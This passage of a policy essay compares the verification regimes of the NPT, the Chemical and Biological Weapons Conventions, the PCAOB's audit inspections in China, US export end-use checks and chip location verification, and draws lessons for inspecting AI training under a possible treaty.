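| **Facilities under safeguards in 2022** | 1 | 2 |
| **Additional Protocol in force** | January 2009 | March 2002 |
| **Visits under the protocol** | Yes, subject to the national-security exclusion | None |

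The American terms are far more open than China's, but in practice each country has one or two facilities under safeguards.

### What the five gained and what it cost

The NPT now covers nearly the whole world. As of 30 June 2025, only three of its members without nuclear weapons had not brought a full safeguards agreement into force, according to the IAEA (2025). In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The five nuclear-weapon states would almost certainly not have accepted the same inspections of their weapons programmes in 1968, so without the exemption there would probably have been no treaty, or they would not have joined it.

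The five nuclear-weapon states also had a reason for secrecy beyond self-interest. Article I of the NPT forbids them to help other countries get nuclear weapons, and an inspector who toured a warhead factory could learn how to build a warhead. The 1997 text therefore has the five accept only measures consistent with Article I. The same concern would apply to AI if inspectors could learn how to train a dangerous model. This concern justifies keeping inspectors away from designs, but not from every building where the military works.

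The exemption leaves the programmes that produce nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons uninspected. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's annual conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states covers only material in "selected facilities". Safeguards were never meant to detect or prevent a nuclear build-up like China's.

The grievance persists. The five nuclear-weapon states have repeatedly called for every state to adopt an Additional Protocol and for others to treat it as a key test of commitment to the NPT, though two of the five allow no visits under their own protocols. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not begun negotiating one by October 2024. Their reasons vary, and Egypt's has more to do with Israel, which has never joined the NPT. But during the 1996 talks, Brazil objected specifically to letting the nuclear-weapon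 states choose which measures to accept.

In 2010 the NPT's members called by consensus for wider safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states, applied as economically as possible. They put off equal treatment until "the complete elimination of nuclear weapons". At an IAEA board meeting in June 2013, one governor again urged the five to open more plants to inspection, particularly those that enrich uranium or recover plutonium from used fuel.

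It is hard to tell how much harm the grievance has done. Hibbs thinks most countries without nuclear weapons care much more about disarmament than about unequal inspections, and doubts that more inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states would win much support for other treaties. No state has left the NPT over unequal inspections. The inequality has mostly made it harder to strengthen the rules, because governments that already accept more inspection than the five ask why they should accept still more.

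### An AI treaty on the same model

The exemption makes more sense in the NPT than it would in an AI treaty. NPT inspectors look for new nuclear powers, and the five exempt states already have nuclear weapons, so exempting them does little to weaken the inspections. If an AI treaty's main concern is what the leading developers build next, exempting the United States and China would exclude the sites that most need inspecting. According to Epoch AI's figures, inspectors with full access everywhere else would see less than a fifth of the AI compute added since 2022.

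Wide membership would also matter less for an AI treaty than for the NPT. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons by now, so the NPT needed almost all of them to join, while very few countries could train a frontier model today. An AI treaty that exempted the leading countries might still be useful if it stopped companies from moving forbidden work to third countries, and it would become more useful if training got cheaper. But it would limit the spread of advanced AI while doing little about the risks from the models that American and Chinese companies are training.

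A voluntary offer looks like a compromise between exemption and full inspection, but a government could still hide a forbidden training run at a site it had not listed. Suppose it has 100 large data centres and lists 80, and inspectors choose four of those each year. A run placed at random among the 100 would have a 4% chance of inspection that year. At one of the 20 unlisted sites the chance would be zero, even if inspectors visited all 80 listed ones, and only satellites or spies could detect the run.

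The words "direct national security significance" would also exclude much more in AI than in the nuclear industry. In 1967 the American civilian and military nuclear industries were separate enough for Johnson to offer more than 80 reactors for inspection. During the 1997 talks, France explained that the five countries' agreements differed because civilian and military work overlapped in some of them and not in others. In AI the overlap is large, since the Pentagon buys computing from the same companies that serve the public. The American nuclear agreement allows a facility to be removed from the list of sites open to inspection once it becomes associated with national-security work. Under a similar rule for AI, a data centre might be removed as soon as the Pentagon rented part of it. Other countries would learn of the removal, but they wouldn't know whether the Pentagon was using the data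 centre for a secret training run or for routine work such as payroll.

Other countries would probably object much as West Germany and Japan did. A company in Japan or the United Arab Emirates would have to show foreign inspectors its machines and records while its American and Chinese competitors did not. West Germany and Japan had influence because the NPT would have meant little without them. The countries that make AI chips and chipmaking equipment may have similar influence today.

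Even a generous voluntary offer would not address the suspicion between Washington and Beijing. Johnson made his offer to reassure allies about commercial competition. It did not help the United States monitor the Soviet Union, and the two superpowers later negotiated separate treaties with equal inspection rights for that purpose. If an AI treaty copied the NPT, the United States and China would still need a second agreement to inspect each other, which would be harder to reach.

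Voluntary offers could give inspectors practice. Inspectors tried out their methods at the Portsmouth centrifuge plant, and China's foreign ministry describes working with the IAEA on safeguards for a new type of reactor that the agency had selected. An AI inspectorate could use a few commercial data centres to test whether its chip counts and log checks work and how much they reveal. It should be able to choose the sites from a long list, as the IAEA does, because a government would otherwise offer its least interesting ones.

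Either government could make such an offer without waiting for the other. But the American agreement did not take effect until 13 years after Johnson's speech, and China did not make its own offer until almost 18 years after the speech.

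## Chemical and biological treaties and inspections of private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, subjects the United States and China to the same inspections as the other 191 members, including visits to private factories that have never made a weapon. It has no privileged class like the five nuclear powers in the NPT. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also applies equally to all its members, but it has no inspectors. Members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would have created an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly to protect American companies' secrets.

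### Routine visits to chemical plants

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. Governments must declare plants that handle these chemicals above set quantities, along with many plants that make other organic chemicals.

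The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses which declared plants to visit. For Schedule 3 plants, it picks sites at random by computer, weighting the draw by geography and by what it already knows about each site. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours, in which plant staff describe the site, its safety rules and any restrictions on access. The inspectors then tour the plant, question staff and read records to confirm that the government's declaration is accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals.

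Inspectors rarely visit most plants. American law limits routine inspections of a plant handling Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals to two a year, unless the owner agrees to more. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports restoring the number of industry inspections to 241 worldwide. The stricter AI proposals would station inspectors permanently at a handful of companies, which would place a much heavier burden on each one.

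### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can also ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse.

A country's request for an inspection must name the suspected violation and give the evidence for it. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, nine of the other 39 members can prevent it from stopping the inspection by declining to vote against the request. Great powers have no veto on this council,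 unlike in the UN Security Council.

The deadlines below come from the convention's verification annex, in *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, and apply to undeclared sites.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team lands | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
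| 24 hours after landing | The host accepts the boundary the accuser drew, or proposes another |
| 36 hours after landing | The host delivers the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours after landing | The host lets the team in |

A host that objects to the accuser's boundary can propose another, but it must enclose the whole area the accuser named. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary stands. The host gains three days but still has to open the original area. Meanwhile, the inspectors film the exits and can check goods vehicles leaving the site, but they cannot search people or private cars.

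Once the team is inside, the host can limit what it sees through managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It can have the inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In a complex of 20 buildings with one secret workshop, inspectors who chose five would have a 25% chance of finding it. In exceptional cases, the host can admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

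The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The team must also assess in the final report how much access the host gave. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

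These rules suit chemistry because chemical work leaves physical traces. A host with five days' warning could scrub a reactor and still leave residue in a drain. In that time, a data centre's operator could erase its logs and send the model weights elsewhere, and an employee could carry out a copy in a pocket. An AI treaty with these deadlines would need tamper-resistant equipment that was already recording before the request.

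Not all of the protections carry over either. If a pesticide plant logs off its computers, inspectors can still check most of its chemistry, but doing the same in a data centre would hide almost everything they had come to check. The rule about samples is more promising, because inspectors learn only whether a banned chemical is present. An AI inspection would ideally give a similar yes-or-no answer about a training run.

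### Why no state has requested one

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although members have accused one another of violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a report to Congress from November 2003, lists American accusations from that August. The State Department believed that China was actively researching offensive chemical weapons and had undeclared facilities and possibly a stockpile. It also accused Iran, Russia and Sudan.

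At an OPCW conference that April, the American delegation had said that a challenge inspection would be ineffective at finding hidden weapons and might clear a guilty country. This worry is reasonable. Suppose officials are 70% sure that a country has a secret stockpile, and an inspection would have a 30% chance of finding it. If the inspection found nothing, their confidence should fall only to about 62%, but other governments might well take the result as proof that the country had no stockpile.

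An accuser also has to hand over evidence, which can expose its spies or intercepts, and it has options other than requesting an inspection. After chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions, and in April 2018 the United States, Britain and France launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. Syria had a record of failing to cooperate with the OPCW, so it is far from clear that an inspection would have worked.

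No state has requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades, so the first request would be an extraordinary diplomatic event, which gives governments another reason not to make it. The procedure may still deter some cheating, since a violator can't be sure that nobody will use it. Most of the AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, but their designers probably shouldn't count on states to request them. New START's annual quota of 18 visits worked much better in this respect, because each side used its quota routinely and didn't have to accuse the other of cheating.

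### What the United States attached

In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of the chemical weapons treaty in Geneva that provided for short-notice inspections the host could not refuse. By 1991 the United States was asking for more protection for sensitive sites, a retreat from its own proposal similar to the one it had made in the INF talks.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997, with 28 conditions. One of them, in *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC* (1997), instructs the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently if the president finds that another member's violation threatens American security. But section 307 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. That section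 is still in the US Code.

The treaty contains no such right. Its managed access rules already let the host country cover secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the American clause matters mainly where those rules would not be enough. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service warned that using the clause could put the United States in violation of the treaty, and that even an unused clause would encourage other countries to write their own. No country has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to use the clause against one.

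The Senate also demanded a promise that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, certified this. The rule protects companies from foreign laboratories that might test samples for more than banned chemicals. It also means other members have to trust an analysis done in the United States, and supporters of the treaty complained that this undermined confidence in the results.

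Congress gave companies several more protections:

- Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not look at research, pricing, sales, personnel or patent data.
- An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but nobody from the federal agencies for the environment or workplace safety may come along. Companies therefore don't have to fear that a treaty inspection will lead to a fine for something else.
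- A company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the US government for compensation. If it makes a plausible initial case, the government has to disprove it.
- The United States must impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose leak makes it liable, and for at least five on a foreign government that knowingly encouraged a leak.

By late 2003, more than six years after the treaty took effect, no one had been prosecuted for unlawful disclosure. This is mildly reassuring, although a company may never learn that someone copied its secrets.

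The first of these protections, the exclusion of research data, would be a problem if applied to AI companies, because inspectors would need that data to judge a training run. A treaty would have to override the exclusion or give up that part of the inspection. Compensation would also be expensive, since a claim over stolen weights could be far larger than one over a chemical process.

### Warrants for foreign inspectors

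The treaty binds the US government, but most of the plants belong to companies, and the Fourth Amendment protects companies against unreasonable searches. Under the Senate's conditions, nothing in the treaty requires the United States to do anything the Constitution prohibits. An owner may therefore turn inspectors away "for any reason or no reason", in the words of the 1998 act. The government must then go to a judge, and what it has to prove depends on the kind of inspection.

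A routine inspection needs only an administrative warrant, which the Supreme Court had already accepted for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The government can get one without suspecting the company of anything, by showing that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it according to the rules. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly.

A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, which is much harder to get. The government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and describe what the inspectors will search. Much of the evidence would come from the accusing country. If China asked to inspect a private laboratory in California, American lawyers would have to use Chinese evidence to persuade an American judge within the few days the treaty allows.

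The treaty requires the host country to give the greatest possible access, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. The United States might therefore still be complying if a judge refused to issue a warrant, but probably not if the president refused access on security grounds. Chinese officials might not see a difference between the two refusals.

An AI treaty would face the same limits. American courts would probably allow routine inspections of declared data centres if inspectors chose them by a neutral method. Whether courts would allow a challenge inspection of a private laboratory would be uncertain in each case. Permanent inspectors fit this system worst, because a warrant under the 1998 act must state the latest date on which the inspection will end. Congress could perhaps require developers to admit inspectors as a condition of a licence to train large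 models. Courts have allowed inspections without warrants in a few heavily regulated businesses, such as mining and gun dealing, but it is unclear whether they would do the same for AI.

The government cannot make a company's consent to chemical inspections a condition of a contract, because the 1998 act bars agencies from requiring contractors to waive constitutional rights in connection with the treaty. If an AI law copied this provision, the Pentagon could not require Amazon or Google to admit inspectors in return for cloud contracts.

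### China as a host

During the negotiations, China was among the governments that wanted tighter limits on challenge inspections. When it signed the treaty in January 1993, it warned other members not to abuse verification at the expense of a state's sovereignty and security. Its view had changed little 15 years later. China's *Position Paper* (2008) calls challenge inspection an important and unique tool, but says members should first make every effort to settle their doubts by consultation. It also calls for penalties for abuse, which it lists among several issues that members had not resolved.

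China has long hosted routine inspections. By the end of 2024 it had received 701, more than any other OPCW member, according to a Chinese government white paper published by China Daily. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial plants. In November 2025 China told other members that it had accepted 33 industry inspections a year for three years in a row. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, put the industrial total at more than 540 and said there were no outstanding issues. Tan (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador TAN Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, noted that China also pays over a fifth of the OPCW's budget, second only to the United States.

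The clean record is as reported by China, and it doesn't contradict the American accusations of 2003, because routine inspections cover declared plants and the State Department was worried about undeclared ones. Only a challenge inspection could have tested those accusations.

Still, these visits are the best evidence that Beijing will let foreign officials into ordinary Chinese factories year after year. By contrast, China has only two facilities under nuclear safeguards. It has the world's largest chemical industry and would have a lot to lose from the treaty's trade restrictions if it stayed outside. The terms also suit China because the inspectors come from an international body and check a declaration that the Chinese government wrote.

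China is much less comfortable with inspectors who assign blame. Both ambassadors objected to the OPCW team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks, saying it goes beyond the convention. They were more supportive of inspections that put pressure on another country, and asked for stronger OPCW monitoring of Japan's slow destruction of the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War. If China took the same approach to AI, it might accept regular checks on declared data centres long before it accepted investigations of suspected undeclared ones.

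### How the biological protocol collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention relies on consultation and voluntary reports. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built up a weapons programme that these measures never detected. Defectors exposed the programme, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol, and by 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. A new agency would have occasionally visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

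On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He gave three main reasons:

1. The protocol would not detect cheating. The same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and a small secret laboratory is easy to hide.
2. It would put biodefence secrets at risk. Inspectors might learn which diseases American troops were protected against, and therefore which they were not.
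3. It would put confidential business information at risk, particularly in the drug and biotechnology industries.

Supporters replied that the protocol was never meant to find every hidden laboratory. Declarations and visits would make cheating harder and more expensive, and would let members pursue suspicions they otherwise could not. On secrecy, they pointed to managed access, which already protected chemical plants, and to trial visits in Britain and elsewhere where hosts had kept their secrets. Some added that the draft was weak partly because American negotiators had insisted on limiting the visits.

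The United States called the inspections both too weak and too intrusive. Both complaints can be true if catching cheating takes more access than a host can safely give, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. The argument about biodefence was probably the strongest of the three. Weeks later *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet to study the threat. The government called this work defensive and legal. Another country's inspectors might well have disagreed, which gives Washington a reason to refuse inspections and other countries a reason to want them.

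At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and the group never met again. American opposition was decisive, but the draft might have failed anyway, because China, Iran and several others also had objections, notably to Western export controls.

Members returned to the subject in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification on its agenda. The group has until the next review conference, due by 2027, to finish its work, and in 2026 the convention still has no inspectors. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. This was a notable change of tone, although software that analyses data requires less of a host than on-site inspections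 do.

### Why drug companies backed one treaty and fought the other

The main associations of both the chemical and drug industries supported ratification of the chemical treaty and strongly endorsed its rules on confidentiality, according to the Congressional Research Service. A few years later, the drug makers' association, by then called PhRMA, opposed routine and random visits under the biological protocol and would accept investigations only where there was serious suspicion of a violation. Because the same companies took different positions on the two agreements, the explanation must lie mostly in the treaties rather than in differences between the industries.

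One difference between the two agreements was their effect on trade. The chemical treaty restricts exports of listed chemicals to countries that have not joined, and the restrictions tightened over time. American manufacturers would have lost customers if the Senate had rejected the treaty. Drug companies would have faced no comparable loss if the United States had stayed out of the biological protocol, so joining would have brought them burdens and almost no benefit.

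Biological inspections would also have exposed companies' secrets more than chemical ones. A chemical inspector can look only for listed substances, but a biological inspector has to understand what a facility is growing and why, which brings the visit much closer to the company's research. A drug company may spend years developing a strain that produces a valuable protein, and an inspector who carried away a few cells on a swab could in principle grow more. Supporters of the protocol answered that hosts could control sampling, and they were probably right that most visits would have been harmless. But a company with one very valuable strain had little reason to accept even a small risk of having it copied.

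The chemical industry had also helped to shape the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its trade association advised the American negotiators for years and took part in trial inspections, so its members knew what a visit would involve before the Senate voted. PhRMA became involved in the biological talks later, mostly as an opponent of on-site visits.

AI companies have more in common with the drug companies. Model weights resemble the valuable microbe because a thief needs only one copy. Inspectors would have no list of forbidden programs to check for, and they would have to look at research to judge a training run. The inspections would also concentrate on a few companies whose value depends on staying ahead of one another.

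Negotiators and governments could still create some of the conditions that won over the chemical industry. Negotiators can involve companies early, run trial inspections at volunteer sites, and limit what inspectors record. Governments can promise compensation for leaks. Trade restrictions would be harder to copy. A treaty could forbid members to sell advanced chips to nonmembers, which would give China a strong reason to join. The ban would put much less pressure on American AI companies, whose main chip designer is also American, unless it also covered chipmaking in Taiwan or access to foreign customers.

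## Foreign checks on Chinese companies and on AI chips

International inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants, but American officials have also tried to check on Chinese companies themselves, and Beijing has reacted in different ways. In 2022 Beijing let an American regulator read the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, after refusing for more than a decade. In 2025 it summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over fears that outsiders could track the company's processors or switch them off. Neither episode was about a treaty, but both are recent and involve the two countries that would have to agree to an AI treaty.

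### Why China kept the audit papers closed

A company that sells shares in New York must have an accounting firm check its accounts. The firm's audit papers record how it did the work, and may include contracts, bank confirmations and notes of interviews with managers. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect these firms wherever they are based. Its inspectors pick a few audits and read the papers to see whether the auditor did the job properly. The inspectors work in more than 50 jurisdictions, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on its agreement with China.

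China objected on grounds of sovereignty and secrecy. Rules from 2009 required auditors of companies listed abroad to keep their papers in China, and put Chinese officials in charge of any on-site inspection. A revised securities law, in force since March 2020, barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and barred anyone there from sending securities documents abroad without permission. Some of the worry about secrets was plausible, since the papers on a state oil company could describe its reserves and those on a technology company could name its government customers.

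The Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms had to break either American or Chinese law. In December 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, brought a case against them for withholding documents. The firms answered that Chinese law forbade them to hand the documents over. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, too little to change policy in Beijing.

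### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq exchange, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which works like this:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting accounting firms completely.
2. The SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms.
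3. After three consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in those companies' shares on American markets.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, so the ban could have begun in 2024. It threatened about $1.5 trillion of securities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022). Congress had made the ban automatic, so nobody in Washington had to make a further decision to impose it. A president might have hesitated to do so, because American investors would have lost money too.

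China began to soften its position in the spring of 2022. In March the SEC named the first companies at risk, Chinese shares fell sharply, and Vice Premier Liu He promised progress in the talks. Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) dates the change to April, when China's securities regulator proposed dropping the rule that Chinese officials must lead on-site inspections and began passing on documents the PCAOB had requested for its investigations.

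On 12 August, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of the listing and low trading volume there. Their departure meant that the PCAOB could not inspect the papers from their future audits. China signed its agreement with the PCAOB two weeks later.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The agreement of 26 August 2022 was a Statement of Protocol between the PCAOB, China's securities regulator and its finance ministry. Two further agreements covered inspections and investigations, according to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*. Under these terms, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its staff could read complete audit papers, keep the information they needed, and interview or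 take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

China's securities regulator described the same agreement differently. It said the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews, and that the terms bound both sides equally. The two descriptions are compatible, since the Americans could choose what to request and Chinese officials could hand it over. Each government could tell its public that it had defended its principles.

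China's regulator said that audit papers should not normally contain state secrets, and China never conceded that foreigners could read them. Rules the regulator issued in February 2023 made companies responsible for screening what they gave their auditors and for getting approval before sharing anything secret. The PCAOB agreed that its inspectors could read a few sensitive items, such as personal data, without keeping a copy. The two sides also held the inspections in Hong Kong, which is Chinese territory but has its own legal system, so the Americans did not have to work in mainland offices.

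More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong from September to November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December describes how they tested the agreement. They chose from the kinds of audits China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits and later added three, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. They asked for documents in two batches and received both on time. They also gave the Chinese regulator a list of witnesses and had taken all scheduled testimony by 11 November.

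The PCAOB concluded on 15 December that Chinese authorities had not withheld or redacted anything, and it cancelled its 2021 findings. The regulator was judging its own inspection and plainly wanted to announce a success, but it had little reason to be lenient because many in Congress would have been glad to hear that China had cheated.

The inspectors' reports, published the following May, listed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. According to the PCAOB's preliminary assessment, the problems resembled those it had found in first inspections elsewhere. Eight audits can't rule out large frauds at other companies, but in these eight, China seems to have spent years shielding fairly ordinary mistakes from inspection. This is another reason not to treat a refused inspection as proof of guilt.

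After China cooperated in 2022, the PCAOB planned to reassess its access every year, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* (2022). Later that December, Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three mainland and Hong Kong firms, along with several individuals, a total of $7.9 million, which showed that it could punish firms as well as inspect them. By the middle of 2025 it had not reversed its 2022 decision that it had complete access. The arrangement appears to have survived into 2026, but it is much less clear how complete the access is now than it was in the autumn of 2022.

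The audit inspections are the best evidence so far that Beijing will let officials of a rival government choose what to inspect at Chinese firms. However, audit papers can be taken to Hong Kong for inspection, which isn't possible with a data centre. AI inspectors could perhaps read usage logs or rerun declared jobs at a similar site outside the mainland, but they would have to enter the mainland to count chips. The most sensitive state companies could also escape the audit inspections by delisting from New York stock exchanges, much as the United States can remove a nuclear plant from its list of facilities open to safeguards inspections.

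### Visits to Chinese buyers

The US Commerce Department runs a second kind of check in China, called an end-use check. When an American company exports sensitive technology, an official may visit the buyer, before or after the shipment, to see whether the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. These visits depend on China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges them and sends someone along. By October 2022, according to American officials, the ministry had not allowed one for more than two years.

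On 7 October 2022, the day it announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China, the Commerce Department introduced a penalty for blocked checks:

1. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, the department can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters then face extra paperwork and lose the use of licence exemptions when they sell to it.
2. If the government goes on blocking the check for another 60 days, the department can start moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters then generally need a licence for anything American that they sell to the company, and officials often refuse one.

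The department put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day. The visits resumed within weeks, and in mid-December the department removed about 25 Chinese organisations that had passed their checks. It removed another 27 in August 2023. Russia kept blocking checks, and in December 2022 the department moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine, so its companies had little American trade left to lose.

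The timing suggests that the rule worked, but other things changed too. President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that November, and both governments were trying to calm relations. China also began lifting its strict pandemic controls, which had made any visit difficult. Still, the contrast with Russia makes it likely that the threat was part of the reason.

Both American laws put pressure on companies for their government's actions. A Chinese manufacturer couldn't order its commerce ministry to admit an inspector, but it could complain about losing its suppliers. Businesses that would lose from a refusal may therefore lobby for inspections, whereas American drug companies lobbied against them during the talks on biological weapons.

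An end-use check is a modest form of inspection. The ministry knows about it in advance, and the official sees where a machine is on one day, though the owner could move it the next week.

### Chips that report their location

A few officials can't visit every buyer of AI chips, and smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China. American lawmakers have therefore proposed getting evidence of the chips' location from the chips themselves. In May 2025 they introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of checking that exported chips haven't been diverted.

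The method that has drawn most attention is ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after five thousandths of a second, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away. The island of Hainan, in China's far south, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or anywhere farther north. The reply doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or anything about the work it is doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that this protects privacy without enabling government surveillance, and that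 reliable checks would let the United States approve more exports.

A slow reply proves much less, because a bad connection or an operator can delay a message. A smuggled chip also would not have to reply at all. Suppose an exporter sells 100,000 chips and smugglers take 1,000 of them offline. If 2% of the others also fail to reply for innocent reasons, almost 3,000 chips will not reply, and only about a third of those will be smuggled. Someone would still have to visit to find out which ones were smuggled. The method also assumes that nobody can copy the secret key out of the chip and use it to reply from another place.

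### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a lower-performance chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal security. The US government had stopped sales of the H20 in April and agreed to let them resume earlier in July.

The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents, but published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding tracking features to its chips, according to Vietnam Star.

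Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply aimed at Washington as much as at Beijing. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a failed American plan of the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted calls. He accepted tools that track or disable a device if the owner chooses to install them and controls them.

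Reber's objection would also apply to some AI treaties. A mechanism that let inspectors stop a forbidden training run could let an enemy stop a permitted one, perhaps during a war. A location check is less dangerous because it doesn't have to include any way to control the chip. But a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm, even by taking the chip apart, that it has no hidden functions. The H20 has about 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia keeps much of its design and internal software secret.

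Beijing may have had other motives, so it is hard to tell how much of the complaint came from fear. It wants Chinese companies to buy chips from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and a security scare gives them a reason to switch. In August Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and in September they reportedly told the largest technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. The summons also warned American lawmakers that Nvidia could lose its Chinese customers if its chips were tracked.

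The United States has made the same kind of judgement about Chinese equipment. In November 2022 its communications regulator banned approvals for the sale of new Huawei and ZTE telecoms gear on national-security grounds. It did not have to prove that any particular device contained a backdoor. If China proposed to put its own reporting devices in American data centres, American officials would probably react much as the Cyberspace Administration did.

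### From draft bill to defence package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' record of the bill, *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case made the effort more urgent.

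The bill doesn't necessarily require chips to send location pings. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several possible methods, including periodic on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips, and location pings. As Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) explains, the committee's 2026 text would require only one of these methods, and the Commerce Department would decide which. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

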